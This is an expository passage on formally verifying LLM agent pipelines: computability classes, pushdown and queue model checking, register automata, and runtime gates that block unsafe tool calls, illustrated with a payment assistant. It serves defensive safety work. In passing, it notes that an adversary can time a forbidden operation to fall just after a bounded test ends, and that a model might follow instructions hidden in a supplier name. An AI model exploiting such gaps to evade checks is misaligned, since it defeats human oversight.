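A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs the next one. Its context window is the longest sequence it can read at once. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves that a language model with a fixed window is equivalent to a finite-state machine. The machine has one state for every possible content of the window. When the model or the user adds a token, the oldest token drops out and the machine moves to the state for the new content. Conversely, a two-token window is enough to imitate any finite-state machine, because one token can store the machine's state and the other its latest input.

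The second direction treats the language model as an arbitrary function from windows to tokens, but Viriyasuthee notes that transformers, the networks behind current models, are weaker. A safety proof needs only the first direction, since it requires a machine that can do everything the model can do. The proof also assumes that the same window always produces the same output. Random sampling gives some states several possible successors but does not add states.

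This finiteness is of little practical use. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of 100,000 tokens, there are

(10⁵)^100,000 = 10^500,000

full windows. One window fits into about 1.7 million bits, or roughly 200 kilobytes, so storing a single state is easy. But a computer that had examined a billion states per second since the Big Bang would have covered only about 4 × 10²⁶ of them. A search could skip most windows if large groups of them were known to behave alike, but finiteness alone gives no reason to expect that.

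Modellers therefore usually treat the language model as an oracle that can return any allowed output at every step, so the size of the state space depends only on what the rest of the pipeline can store.

### Nested sub-tasks and retrieval

Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, sort agents into three classes by the memory that the software framework lets them keep between steps. They illustrate the classes with three designs for an agent that books flights:

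- An agent that stores only a destination, a date and a budget, each from a finite list, is finite-state.
- An agent that can interrupt one task for another, such as checking the calendar before booking, and must finish the new task before resuming the old one, is a pushdown automaton. This is a finite-state machine with an unlimited stack, of which it can read and change only the top.
- An agent that can collect files or notes without limit and reread any of them has the power of a Turing machine.

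Viriyasuthee reaches the same three levels by describing an agent's work as a graph of tasks. Each task has a goal and a response, both from finite sets, and the agent sees only its current task and a limited number of neighbouring ones. In the hierarchical version, each task can have only a limited number of children. The agent can open a sub-task below the current task and completes it to return to the parent. Viriyasuthee proves that this version is equivalent to a deterministic pushdown automaton. Opening a sub-task pushes the parent's context onto the stack, and completing it pops that context and adds the response.

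A payment assistant of this kind might open the task "verify the supplier", which opens "find the company register entry", which opens another search. The assistant has infinitely many states if nothing limits the depth of this nesting.

Retrieval can raise computational power further. In Viriyasuthee's strongest hierarchical version, the system gives every task a reference number, and the agent can retrieve the latest response stored under a matching number. This is enough to simulate a Turing machine. The stack of waiting tasks holds the tape to the left of the head, and the retrieval store holds the tape to the right. The agent moves right by opening a sub-task with the next reference number and retrieving the symbol stored there, and moves left by completing the task and returning to the parent.

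In common retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model looks up documents with a query based only on its current context. This does not add this power in Viriyasuthee's model. A finite context allows only finitely many possible queries, so if each query returns the latest matching response, the store behaves like a finite table.

These equivalences depend on assumptions that a real framework may break:

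- **Children per task.** Without the limit on children, one task can accumulate an unlimited record of inputs, and Viriyasuthee treats the hierarchical version as Turing complete.
- **Hidden channels.** A sub-task must pass information back only through its response. If it can also write to an unlimited file that other tasks reread, the pushdown model leaves out behaviour. Koohestani and colleagues point out that even finite-state agents have Turing power when they share such a store, because the agents act as the machine's control and the store as its tape.
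- **Finite alphabets.** Both classifications assume finitely many inputs and actions, which excludes arbitrary payment amounts and supplier names unless the modeller groups them into finitely many classes.

A framework's name is a poor guide to its computational class. Viriyasuthee classifies ReAct, a common pattern in which an agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls, as a pushdown system. Koohestani and colleagues classify it as finite-state if the agent rereads only a bounded window of its history, and as Turing complete if it can reread an unlimited store.

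Koohestani and colleagues recommend choosing the weakest class that can perform the task, but this choice can make the agent much slower. Viriyasuthee considers a job with N steps in which each step uses the results of all earlier ones. An agent with stateful retrieval needs on the order of N² log N operations. If responses have a constant size and cannot carry a list of earlier results, a purely hierarchical agent has to recompute shared results and needs on the order of 2^N operations. For 30 steps, ignoring constant factors, the formulas give about 4,400 operations for the agent with stateful retrieval and at least 500 million for the hierarchical one.

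### Checking a pipeline with one stack

A pushdown system has finitely many control locations and stack symbols. A rule ⟨p, γ⟩ → ⟨q, w⟩ applies in location p when γ is on top of the stack. It moves the system to q and replaces γ with the string w. A configuration consists of the location and the whole stack, which has no length limit, so there are infinitely many configurations.

Suppose a payment task m waits for a sub-task t, and no approval has arrived. The location is *open*, and the monitor for the payment rule moves the system to *violated* if the tool pays now. Three rules describe a faulty assistant, where ε is the empty string:

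- ⟨*open*, t⟩ → ⟨*open*, t t⟩: the sub-task delegates to another sub-task.
- ⟨*open*, t⟩ → ⟨*open*, ε⟩: the sub-task returns without an approval.
- ⟨*open*, m⟩ → ⟨*violated*, ε⟩: the payment task resumes and pays anyway.

The stack can be t m, t t m, t t t m and so on, so listing all reachable configurations would never end. In *Reachability Analysis of Pushdown Automata*, Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler represent infinite sets of configurations by a finite automaton that reads the stack from top to bottom. The automaton has one start state for each control location. For the payment rule, it initially accepts every stack in location *violated*.

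The algorithm then works backwards. For each rule ⟨p, γ⟩ → ⟨q, w⟩, if the automaton can read w from the start state of q and end in some state r, the algorithm adds a transition labelled γ from the start state of p to r. The faulty assistant's payment rule adds a transition labelled m from *open* to *violated*. The return rule adds a loop labelled t at *open*, and the delegation rule adds no transitions. The automaton now accepts *open* with any number of t's above an m. This includes the initial stack t m, so the assistant can pay without approval.

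If the payment task instead queries the desk again whenever it has no approval, the algorithm never adds the transition from *open* to *violated*, so the payment rule holds at every nesting depth. The algorithm always stops because it adds transitions but never states, and it runs in polynomial time.

In *Model Checking Procedural Programs*, Alur, Bouajjani and Esparza describe a second technique, summarisation, which computes reachability by solving a set of fixpoint equations. For an agent pipeline, this means working out once which results a sub-agent can return from each starting situation, and reusing the answer at every call.

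For arbitrary LTL formulas, Bouajjani and colleagues form the product with a Büchi automaton, as in the finite case. They then look for a location p and a top symbol γ from which the system can pass through an accepting location and return to p with γ on top, without using anything below the original γ. The system can repeat such a loop forever, however deep the stack becomes.

The following table compares the cost with that of a finite graph written out in full:

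| Problem | Explicit finite graph | Pushdown system |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | PSPACE-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| LTL, fixed formula | NL-complete | Polynomial time |
| CTL | P-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| CTL, fixed formula | NL-complete | EXPTIME-complete |

Bouajjani and colleagues proved the LTL results but left the exact complexity of CTL open. Walukiewicz determined it in *Model checking CTL Properties of Pushdown Systems* and also showed that the fragment EF, whose only temporal operators are "in some next state" and "in some reachable state", is PSPACE-complete. *Module checking of pushdown multi-agent systems* (2020) lists the result for a fixed CTL formula.

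The choice of logic therefore matters more than it did for finite composed pipelines, where LTL and CTL were in the same complexity class. Some fixed CTL formulas provably cannot be checked in polynomial time on pushdown systems, but the payment rule can be, because its CTL form only requires deciding whether one kind of configuration is reachable.

These bounds count every control location separately. If the assistant's 1,474,560 composed states become the control locations of a pushdown system, the algorithm is polynomial in that number and therefore exponential in the number of components. Pushdown checking still works in practice. *Efficient Algorithms for Model Checking Pushdown Systems* (2000) reports an efficient implementation, motivated by data-flow analysis and security problems in Java programs.

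### Two agents that each have a stack

Koohestani and colleagues are wrong to state that pushdown agents remain in the pushdown class when they run side by side, each with its own stack, under a finite-state scheduler. The claim fails even for agents that never communicate. Suppose one agent opens n sub-tasks, another opens m, then the first closes its n and the second closes its m. To recognise exactly these sequences, a machine with one stack would have to compare the first agent's n closings with its n openings, which are stored beneath the second agent's m openings. No pushdown automaton can do this for all n and m.

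When two agents that each have a stack can communicate, even reachability becomes undecidable. Their stacks can store a Turing machine's tape, with the part to the left of the head on the first agent's stack and the rest on the second's. To move the head right, the second agent pops a symbol and sends it to the first, which pushes it. Each message carries only one of finitely many symbols. An algorithm that decides whether such a pair ever reaches a bad state could therefore decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine halts.

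The second stack can also come from the property. *Temporal Logics with Language Parameters* (2019) studies an extension of LTL whose operators can refer to patterns of events. Model checking on pushdown systems is EXPTIME-complete if finite automata describe the patterns, but undecidable if the patterns require their own stack. It becomes decidable if each event's type determines whether the system and the property push or pop, because they can then share one stack.

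The usual remedy for communicating agents is to limit the number of context switches. A context is a stretch of the run in which only one agent uses its stack. Bansal and Demri (2012), in *A Note on the Complexity of Model-Checking Bounded Multi-Pushdown Systems*, proved that checking runs with at most k context switches is EXPTIME-complete for an extension of LTL, if k is written in unary (as k tally marks). They also considered phases, in which every agent may push but only one may pop. Limiting phases instead of context switches covers more runs but makes the problem 2EXPTIME-complete.

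*Algorithmic metatheorems for decidable LTL model checking over infinite systems* (2009) shows that the problem is coNP-complete for ordinary LTL with a fixed formula and a given number k of switches. CTL is far harder to check. *Model checking Branching-Time Properties of Multi-Pushdown Systems is Hard* (2012) gives a lower bound that is a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height grows linearly with k.

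If the check finds no violation within ten switches, one may still occur after the eleventh. The check proves safety only if the orchestrator limits the agents to ten switches. Otherwise it is a systematic search for errors, which can be useful when errors tend to need few switches.

### Message queues

Agents often communicate through queues so that a sender can continue without waiting. If a queue has no maximum length, a single finite-state agent can simulate a Turing machine by reading from the front of the queue and writing to the back. The queue stores the tape, with a marker that records the head position and the control state. For each step of the machine, the agent reads the whole queue and writes it back symbol by symbol, changing only the symbols near the marker.

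Two agents with a queue in each direction can do the same if the second agent returns every message it receives. Daniel Brand and Pitro Zafiropulo showed in 1983 that no general algorithm can verify such pairs of finite-state machines. Finite automata can represent sets of queue contents, as they do for stacks, but Bouajjani and colleagues point out that the backward search is not guaranteed to stop for queues.

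A retrieval store that returns its oldest unread entry and deletes it is also a queue, and the agent needs only one query, "next", to use it. Viriyasuthee's argument that a finite set of queries adds no power does not apply to such a store.

Parosh Abdulla and Bengt Jonsson showed in 1993 that reachability becomes decidable again if the queue is lossy, meaning that any message may disappear at any time. If the pipeline can reach a bad state from a queue containing *refuse, pay*, it can also do so from *refuse, ask, pay*, because *ask* may disappear. Adding messages to a dangerous queue therefore leaves it dangerous. By Higman's lemma, any set of queue contents with this property has only finitely many minimal elements, which guarantees that a backward search ends.

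However, Philippe Schnoebelen proved in 2002 that no primitive recursive function bounds the running time in the worst case. Primitive recursive functions include every fixed-height tower of exponentials and much faster-growing functions. Repeated reachability, which the general LTL algorithm relies on, remains undecidable even for lossy queues.

An engineer can still use a lossy model to check a safety rule on a reliable queue. Every run with a reliable queue is also a run of the lossy model in which no message is lost. A proof that the rule holds in the lossy model therefore carries over to the reliable queue, but a violation found in the lossy model may not. For example, if the assistant pays after the message "approval withdrawn" is lost, the error trace is spurious because a reliable queue would not have lost the message.

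### Agents spawned without limit

An orchestrator may start a new agent for each invoice, with no limit on the number of agents. If the agents are finite-state, identical and anonymous, the model only needs to count how many are in each local state, without tracking the order in which they started. It can also count waiting messages without tracking their order if agents may process them in any order.

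A Petri net models this kind of counting. It has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. A place might stand for "waiting for approval", with one token for each waiting agent. An approval would move one token to the place for "approved".

Safety questions often become coverability problems, where the task is to decide whether the net can reach at least a given number of tokens in certain places. For example, the payment rule fails if at least one agent can be in "paying without approval". Results by Richard Lipton in 1976 and Charles Rackoff in 1978 together show that coverability is EXPSPACE-complete.

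It is much harder to decide whether the net can reach an exact number of tokens in every place, for example whether the orchestrator can finish with one payment sent and no agents left over. This reachability problem is decidable, but its worst-case complexity grows like the Ackermann function, which outgrows every primitive recursive function. Jérôme Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz proved the upper bound in 2019. Leroux, and independently Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, proved the matching lower bound in 2021.

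Verification becomes undecidable when an orchestrator can wait until all agents of some kind have finished, a common feature that amounts to testing whether a counter is zero. Suppose there are two kinds of agent, and each agent finishes only when the orchestrator tells it to. The number of running agents of each kind then acts as a counter. The orchestrator can add one by starting an agent, subtract one by ending an agent, and test for zero by waiting for all agents of that kind to finish. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two such counters can simulate a Turing machine.

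Krzysztof Apt and Dexter Kozen proved in 1986 that whether a property holds for every team size is undecidable in general, even though each team is finite-state. A row of n agents, one per tape cell, can simulate a Turing machine for as long as the machine uses at most n cells, and raise an alarm if it halts. The rule "no alarm" then holds for every n exactly when the machine never halts. An engineer can check teams of 1, 2 or 50 agents separately, but even if the property holds for all of these, that does not in general prove it holds for 51.

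This is consistent with the result for Petri nets, where agents are anonymous. In Apt and Kozen's setting, agents can have distinct neighbours, so the row can serve as a tape.

### Programs that an agent writes

A coding agent can add unlimited memory and arbitrary control flow to a pipeline through the programs it writes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that the halting problem is undecidable, and Rice's theorem extends this to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs or no programs have. The same problem arises when an agent rewrites its own workflow in a general-purpose programming language.

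*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) applies these classical arguments to a gatekeeper that reads a program and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper is given the exact rule and unlimited time, but each verdict needs a certificate that a machine can check in finite time.

If a program violates a prohibition such as "never perform the forbidden operation", the gatekeeper can run it until the forbidden operation occurs, and the number of steps certifies the violation. But no certificate system can cover all safe programs without also certifying some unsafe ones. For any computation, an agent can write a program that runs the computation and, if the computation halts, performs the forbidden operation. This program is safe exactly when the computation never halts, so a system that certified all safe programs and no unsafe ones would certify it in exactly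 those cases. Searching for a certificate while running the computation would then decide the halting problem.

Pérez-Acle gives a short program whose safety depends on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproven claim that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes. The program checks even numbers in turn and performs the forbidden operation if it finds a counterexample. In his experiment, the program passed every test of up to a million steps.

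The rule "every request eventually gets an answer" has no complete certificate system for either compliance or violation. A finite record covers only finitely many requests, and a missing answer may still arrive. The same is true of confidentiality, which Pérez-Acle defines as publishing the same complete output for either value of a secret.

A time budget makes all these rules decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for the permitted T steps. It cannot always do much better than that. Pérez-Acle constructs a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code, then performs the forbidden operation if the verdict is "safe" and does nothing if it is "unsafe". Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong, so an always-correct gatekeeper must spend close to T steps on this program, up to a constant factor for simulation overhead.

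He also ran the construction against eight gatekeepers with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that simulated the whole budget was right every time. The other seven, including one that simulated half the budget and one that searched the code for the forbidden operation, each gave the wrong answer for its own adversary at every budget.

Random programs were much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and excluded those his methods could not establish as safe or unsafe. Only 1.6% were unsafe. An 8-step test wrongly permitted 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, but a 32-step test missed only 0.2% of them. A 64-step test missed two programs in the whole sample, and tests of 128 or more steps missed none.

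Longer tests did not eliminate errors about confidentiality. From 64 steps onwards, the test wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on program length. In the cases that Pérez-Acle analysed, the two runs published the same endless sequence at different speeds, so one could be ahead of the other whenever the test stopped.

Random instruction sequences are a poor stand-in for the code agents write, and Pérez-Acle does not use these rates to estimate the risk from deployed agents. The rates do show that, despite the hardness result, a short test can be right about most programs in some populations. But an attacker who knows the test can make the forbidden operation occur just after the test ends.

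A gatekeeper also does not have to classify every program. It can use a checkable list that includes every program it must allow and none that it must refuse, and reject everything else, including some safe programs. The Linux kernel's verifier for eBPF, a system for running small programs inside the kernel, works this way. A sandbox can instead block the forbidden operation when the program attempts it. In the worst case, an advance check that is always correct is at most a constant factor faster than such a sandbox.

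### Limits on depth, queues and storage

Real computers have finite memory, so one might object that undecidability is irrelevant. Developers can also cap the nesting depth, the queue length, the number of agents and the size of the store. Koohestani and colleagues recommend step limits, timeouts, token budgets and storage quotas for this reason. If the pipeline enforces such limits and its data values come from a finite set, verification is decidable and the complexity results for finite pipelines apply.

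But the number of states can still be far too large. A queue that holds at most ten messages of 20 kinds has about 10¹³ possible contents, before counting the local states of any agent. A program with m bits of state has at most 2^m configurations. If it runs for that many steps without a violation, it must have repeated a configuration and will never violate the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that an always-correct checker for such programs needs on the order of 2^m steps in the worst case, or about 10¹⁹ steps for 64 bits.

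A limit on nesting depth can even make the check require more computation. With ten kinds of sub-task and a maximum depth of 20, there are about 10²⁰ possible stacks, and a model checker that treats each stack as a separate state cannot list them all. The pushdown algorithm covers every depth in polynomial time. If hitting the limit only stops the run, a rule that holds with unlimited depth also holds with a maximum of 20, so an engineer can often leave the depth limit out of the model.

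A size limit on queues and shared stores makes an exact finite check possible, so the model has to include what happens when the limit is reached. A full queue might block the sender or discard its oldest message. If the real pipeline discards a refusal, a rule that held in a model with blocking queues may fail. Raising the limit requires a new check, because a proof for a queue of ten messages does not generally cover a queue of eleven.

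## Theorems on data from tools and users: unbounded values in a finite workflow

A pipeline with no nested sub-tasks, queues or agent-written programs can still have infinitely many states. Suppose the payment assistant always reads an invoice, asks the approval desk and then pays. The invoice contains a supplier's name, an invoice number and an amount, and nothing limits these values. A single tool call can therefore lead to infinitely many states, although the run has only three steps. The model with 1,474,560 states avoids this by keeping only yes/no facts, such as "supplier known", instead of the values.

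### Approving the right recipient

Leaving out the values can hide errors. If the desk approves a payment to Acme and the tool then pays Birch, the run still satisfies ¬*pay* W *approve*. A stricter rule attaches a recipient r to each event and forbids the tool from performing *pay*(r) until the desk has performed *approve*(r).

Yes/no flags are enough for this rule only if there is a fixed list of recipients. Twenty suppliers need 20 flags, which have about a million combinations. Without a fixed list, no finite-state monitor works. If a monitor has m states, then among m + 1 runs in which the desk approves only one recipient, a different one each time, two runs must leave the monitor in the same state. Call the recipients approved in these two runs r and s. If the tool then pays r, the monitor should accept the payment in the first run and reject it in the second, but it reacts the same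 way in both.

### Register automata

A register automaton is a finite automaton with a fixed number of registers that each store one value from an infinite set. Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez introduced these automata in 1994. Each input event pairs a letter from a finite alphabet, such as *pay*, with a value, such as a recipient. The automaton can store the current value and test whether a later value equals a stored one, but it cannot compare values in any other way.

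One register is enough for the payment rule if each approval cancels the previous one. The automaton stores r on *approve*(r), and a payment to anyone other than r violates the rule. If any number of approvals can be open at once, a deterministic monitor of this kind needs a register for each, so no fixed number is enough.

An algorithm searching a register automaton can ignore the actual values and record only which registers hold equal values and which of them match the current value. If registers can be empty, three registers have 15 possible patterns of equality and ten have 678,570. Demri and Lazić used this method in *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata* to show that deciding whether a nondeterministic register automaton accepts any run is in PSPACE. The problem is PSPACE-complete in general and in NL for a fixed number of registers. For finite runs, it is NP-complete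 in Kaminski and Francez's original version of the automaton, where all registers must hold different values.

The search needs memory logarithmic in the number of control locations and polynomial in the number of registers. If the control locations are the composed states of a pipeline, this memory is polynomial in the size of the pipeline's description. Checking a composed pipeline was already PSPACE-complete without registers, so adding them does not raise the complexity class.

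### Temporal formulas that remember values

LTL needs an extra operator to compare values at different moments. The freeze quantifier ↓ stores the current value in a register, and ↑ tests whether the value at a later position equals the stored one. If *ask* marks a request to pay a recipient, the payment rule becomes

G(*ask* ⇒ ↓(¬(*pay* ∧ ↑) W (*approve* ∧ ↑))).

After each request, this formula forbids payments to the same recipient until the desk has approved that recipient. If the values are invoice numbers instead, the formula G(*pay* ⇒ ↓ X G(*pay* ⇒ ¬↑)) means the tool never pays the same invoice twice.

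Demri and Lazić studied satisfiability, which asks whether any run satisfies a given formula of this kind. Model checking is at least as hard, because a workflow that allows every sequence of events violates a formula exactly when some run satisfies its negation. Satisfiability is decidable for formulas with one register and only future-time operators on finite runs, but no primitive recursive function bounds the running time. It becomes undecidable with a second register, with past-time operators, or with infinite runs.

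Neither of the two payment formulas is that hard to check. To find a violation, a nondeterministic automaton can guess the relevant request or payment, store its value in one register and wait for the forbidden payment. The PSPACE search covers this case. The extreme complexity comes from formulas whose violations can involve an unlimited number of values at once.

### Workflows with a database and external calls

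Many assistants store records in tables instead of a fixed set of registers. *Verification of Relational Data-Centric Dynamic Systems with External Services* (Bagheri Hariri, Calvanese and colleagues, 2012) models such systems as a database, a finite set of actions that change it, and rules for when each action may happen. An action can call an external service, which may return any value. The service can represent a web search, a human approver or a language model under the oracle treatment.

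Checking a finite workflow that can store unboundedly many values from tools and users in its tables is undecidable, even for a safety property G p in which p is a plain yes/no fact. For example, a tool may return new record identifiers, each of which can name a tape cell. One table links every cell to the next, and another stores the symbols. The workflow can then simulate a Turing machine, although it has only finitely many actions and the property mentions no data. Belardinelli, Lomuscio and Patrizi (2013), in *Verification of Agent-Based Artifact Systems*, obtained a similar undecidability result for agents that have their own databases and act on shared business records.

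### Limiting the data held at any one moment

Verification can become decidable if the system is state-bounded, meaning that for some number b, no reachable state contains more than b different values. An assistant that handles one invoice at a time might hold at most four values: the recipient on the invoice, the approved recipient, the invoice number and the approver's name. If it deletes them after each payment, it is state-bounded with b = 4, even though it can pay an unlimited number of suppliers. An assistant that keeps a log of every invoice is not state-bounded. The bound limits only the number of values, so each name can still be arbitrarily long.

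Bagheri Hariri and colleagues turn a state-bounded system into a finite model in two steps:

1. When a tool returns a value, the model keeps one representative for each way in which the result can match the values already present. A supplier's name, for example, may equal the approved recipient or be new.
2. When the value is new, the model reuses a label that has dropped out of the database, if possible. After the assistant has paid Acme and deleted the record, the label "Acme" can stand for the next supplier.

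The second step ensures that the search always ends for state-bounded systems, because without it every invoice could add another label. The finite model satisfies the same formulas as the original, as long as each formula refers to a value only while it remains in the database.

Belardinelli and colleagues also allow formulas to refer to values that have disappeared. They require the system to be uniform: apart from a finite set of named constants, its behaviour may depend only on which values are equal. Swapping "Acme" and "Birch" throughout a permitted step must give another permitted step. They proved that the number of labels needed is at most

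2b + c + max(v, p),

where c is the number of constants, v the number of variables in the formula and p the total number of parameters that the components' actions can carry in one step. The factor of two is there because the model has to compare the values before a step with those after it. With b = 4, two constants, one variable and six parameters, 16 labels are enough.

If the formula never carries a value from one moment to another, b + c + p = 12 labels are enough. The payment rule meets this condition because the model can compare the invoice's recipient with the approved recipient at the moment of payment. Each of the four fields can be empty or hold one of 12 labels, which gives 13⁴ = 28,561 combinations. Merging combinations that differ only in the names of interchangeable labels leaves 372. Multiplying by the assistant's 1,474,560 other states gives about 550 million states, which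 an exhaustive search can still cover.

A real language model is not uniform, since it might favor a familiar supplier over an unknown one or follow an instruction hidden in a supplier's name. The oracle treatment allows the same answers for every name, so the model of the pipeline can still be uniform.

Uniformity can also introduce spurious counterexamples. Suppose an accounting system numbers its invoices 1, 2, 3 and so on, never reusing a number. If the model does not store old numbers, the modeled accounting system may issue one of them again, and the rule "never pay the same invoice twice" can fail in the model but not in reality. Storing all old numbers would prevent this, but the model would no longer be state-bounded.

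### Finding a bound, and what it costs

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary system is state-bounded. Bagheri Hariri and colleagues therefore devised a polynomial-time test. Every system that passes is state-bounded, but some state-bounded systems fail. The test examines how actions copy values between tables and where external calls add new ones. A system fails if one cycle can produce new values indefinitely while another cycle keeps them all.

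For example, an assistant that repeats a web search at every step fails the test if it adds each result to notes that it never deletes, but passes if each result replaces the previous one. A refined version of the test also accepts some assistants that add many results but clear their notes before the next batch arrives.

Engineers who can't establish a bound can still look for errors by exploring only the states with at most b values, then increasing b and repeating. A result proved by Belardinelli and colleagues implies that any violation of a safety rule found this way is also a violation in the full system. If the search finds none, a violation may still occur in a state with more than b values.

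Even with a bound, the finite model can be enormous. A two-column table over ten values has 100 possible rows, so it can have 2¹⁰⁰ different contents. Belardinelli and colleagues proved that model checking over a finite set of values is EXPSPACE-complete in the combined size of that set, the system's description and the formula. To prove hardness, they store a Turing machine's tape in a table with n + 1 columns. Each row contains the n-bit address of a cell and its symbol, so the table can hold a tape of 2ⁿ cells.

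Bagheri Hariri and colleagues state a lower complexity, EXPTIME, for systems that pass their tests. That bound cannot hold for tables of arbitrary width unless EXPTIME equals EXPSPACE, because the wide-table construction needs no external calls and would pass the tests. A workflow with a few fields that each hold a single value avoids the problem, since it is essentially a register automaton.

### Which policies a gate can enforce

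A gate is a deterministic check that allows or blocks a proposed tool call before it executes. It can enforce a rule without anyone building a finite model of the pipeline. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, defines two requirements for such a gate:

- **Soundness:** whatever actions the agent proposes, the actions that the gate lets through never form a bad prefix.
- **Transparency:** if the proposed sequence complies with the policy, the gate changes nothing in it.

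Suppose a policy allows at least one run. Ray proved that a deterministic gate with registers and counters can meet both requirements if and only if the policy is a safety property and an automaton of the same kind recognises its good prefixes, the finite histories that do not yet violate it. The gate runs this automaton alongside the agent and blocks any action that would take the automaton into a rejecting state.

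The policy "every payment eventually gets a confirmation" shows why a transparent gate can enforce only safety properties. When the agent proposes a payment, the gate has to allow it because a confirmation may follow. If none ever does, the gate has allowed a violation that it cannot undo. More generally, any policy that is not a safety property has a violating run whose every finite prefix can be extended to a run that satisfies the policy. A transparent gate must allow each action of that violating run, so it allows the whole run.

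Edit automata, an older model of enforcement, can enforce the confirmation policy by holding back each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate has to decide immediately, so it can enforce fewer policies. Ray showed that allowing the gate to replace actions does not let it enforce more policies, and that allowing it to make random decisions does not let it enforce anything beyond safety properties.

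This theorem covers every sequence of proposals, so it requires no assumptions about the language model and no search of the composed state space. The gate performs only one transition of its automaton for each proposed action. But it does not guarantee that the assistant will finish its task, and blocking an action can change what the agent tries next, as Ray's experiments with gated agents confirm. The theorem also assumes the gate receives correct answers to any question about meaning, such as whether an email contains personal data.

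### Why analysing a policy can be harder than enforcing it

Before deploying a policy, its author may want to know whether it can ever block anything, since a mistake in a condition might mean that the rule never applies. Ray proved that this question is undecidable if the policy has two counters that can increase and decrease, and can test them for zero.

In the proof, the policy executes one instruction of a Minsky two-counter machine each time the agent performs an action called *tick*, and it enters its rejecting state if the machine halts. The policy therefore forbids something exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a machine halts. Enforcing the policy is easy, because the gate only has to execute one instruction per *tick*.

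The proof requires both counters but uses no names or other data values. A single counter that changes by one at a time behaves like a stack with one kind of symbol, so the pushdown algorithm can analyse it.

Ray also identified a class of policies for which the question is in PSPACE. Such a policy may combine three kinds of component:

- **Register monitors** compare values for equality.
- **Per-key monitors** keep a separate copy of the same small automaton, with its own counters, for each key, such as a recipient. Each action names one key and can read or change only that key's copy.
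- **Global counters** form a fixed set, for example one total for each spending category.

Counters in this class never decrease. The policy may compare a counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, only with a constant. Comparing two counters could make the problem undecidable again. For example, the difference between "total paid in" and "total paid out" can fall even though neither total does, and testing whether the totals are equal is the same as testing the difference for zero. The components also may not read one another's state.

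A per-key monitor can check the rule that approval must match the recipient. The monitor's copy for each recipient r starts in *waiting*, moves to *cleared* on *approve*(r), and enters *violated* if *pay*(r) comes first. Any number of approvals can be open at once.

### A spending cap, worked through

Suppose a policy allows total payments of at most €1,000 to each recipient. Without a gate to stop it, an agent makes the following payments:

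| Payment | Acme's total | Birch's total | Acme's saturated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme, €600 | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| Birch, €900 | 600 | 900 | 600 |
| Acme, €300 | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Birch, €50 | 900 | 950 | 900 |
| Acme, €200 | 1,100 | 950 | 1,001, cap violated |

Saturation replaces a total n by min{n, C + 1}, where C is the largest constant the policy compares it with. Here C is 1,000, so the analysis keeps totals from 0 to 1,000 exactly and represents every larger total by 1,001. This loses nothing relevant to the policy because totals never fall, so €1,100 and €5 million both stay above the cap. If refunds could reduce the total, a €200 refund would bring €1,100 back under the cap but not €5 million, and the analysis could not tell the two apart, since it represents both by 1,001.

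Payment amounts saturate in the same way. If one payment counts towards several totals, the analysis has to use the same amount for all of them. Suppose travel spending is capped at €1,000 and total spending at €5,000. A travel payment of €3,000 then counts as €1,001 towards the travel total and €3,000 towards the overall total. If the analysis chose the two amounts separately, it could treat one payment as both €10 and €4,000 and report a spurious violation.

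One saturated total has 1,002 possible values, and three have about a billion combinations. The number 1,000 takes only ten bits to write, so the number of states can be exponential in the length of the policy. The analysis is still in PSPACE because it can generate states one at a time, as with composed pipelines.

It is enough to analyse one recipient. If a run violates the policy, take the first recipient whose cap it exceeds and delete all payments to others. In the example, this leaves payments of €600, €300 and €200 to Acme, which exceed the cap on their own. Conversely, any violation with a single recipient is a violation of the full policy. The policy can therefore block something exactly when it can do so with one recipient, so 1,002 totals cover every case. Tracking ten recipients separately would give 1,002¹⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations, and an unlimited number of recipients would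 give infinitely many.

The gate itself still needs to store a saturated total for every recipient it has seen. Looking up a recipient takes a number of comparisons logarithmic in the number of recipients stored. For a daily cap, the gate can key the totals by recipient and day, so it never needs to reset them. A trusted clock has to supply the day, because otherwise the agent could avoid the cap by giving a false date.

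Ray's PSPACE result covers only the policy. In a real workflow, the payments to Birch may be impossible to delete, for example if the orchestrator makes Acme's last payment only after paying Birch. To check the whole pipeline, an engineer can keep all its actions and let the monitor choose one recipient nondeterministically. The monitor then needs only one register and one saturated total, but the pipeline's own data must still fit a finite model.

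### Which tool outputs fit a finite model

To choose a model for a tool output, an engineer can list everything that the orchestrator, the other tools and the rules do with it:

| Use of the value | Examples | Suitable model |
|---|---|---|
| Copying and comparing for equality | Supplier names, account numbers | Registers or reusable labels, if the number of values held at once has a limit |
| Adding to a total that never falls and comparing that total with constants | Payment amounts, number of emails sent | Saturated counter |
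| Adding and subtracting whole numbers within fixed limits | A refundable balance that must stay between €0 and €1,000 | Ordinary finite state |
| Other calculations, comparing unlimited totals, interpreting text | Currency conversion, refunds compared with payments, email contents | Usually a coarser model |

Whether data values are interchangeable depends on every operation the pipeline performs on them. Supplier names are interchangeable if the orchestrator only compares them for equality, but not if it also pays suppliers in alphabetical order. In that case, the engineer can drop the ordering from the model and allow payments in any order. A safety property proved for this over-approximation also holds for the real pipeline, but a violation found in the model may not be possible in the real pipeline.

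A coarser model can replace free text with the results of the workflow's checks on it, or with a label that records whether the text came from a trusted source. If a classifier checks whether an email contains personal data, the model can allow both "yes" and "no" for every email. A proof then holds even if the classifier makes mistakes, but it covers only rules about the classifier's output. To prove that no personal data leaves the company, the engineer also has to assume that the classifier never misses any.

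## Restrictions that make exact checking cheap

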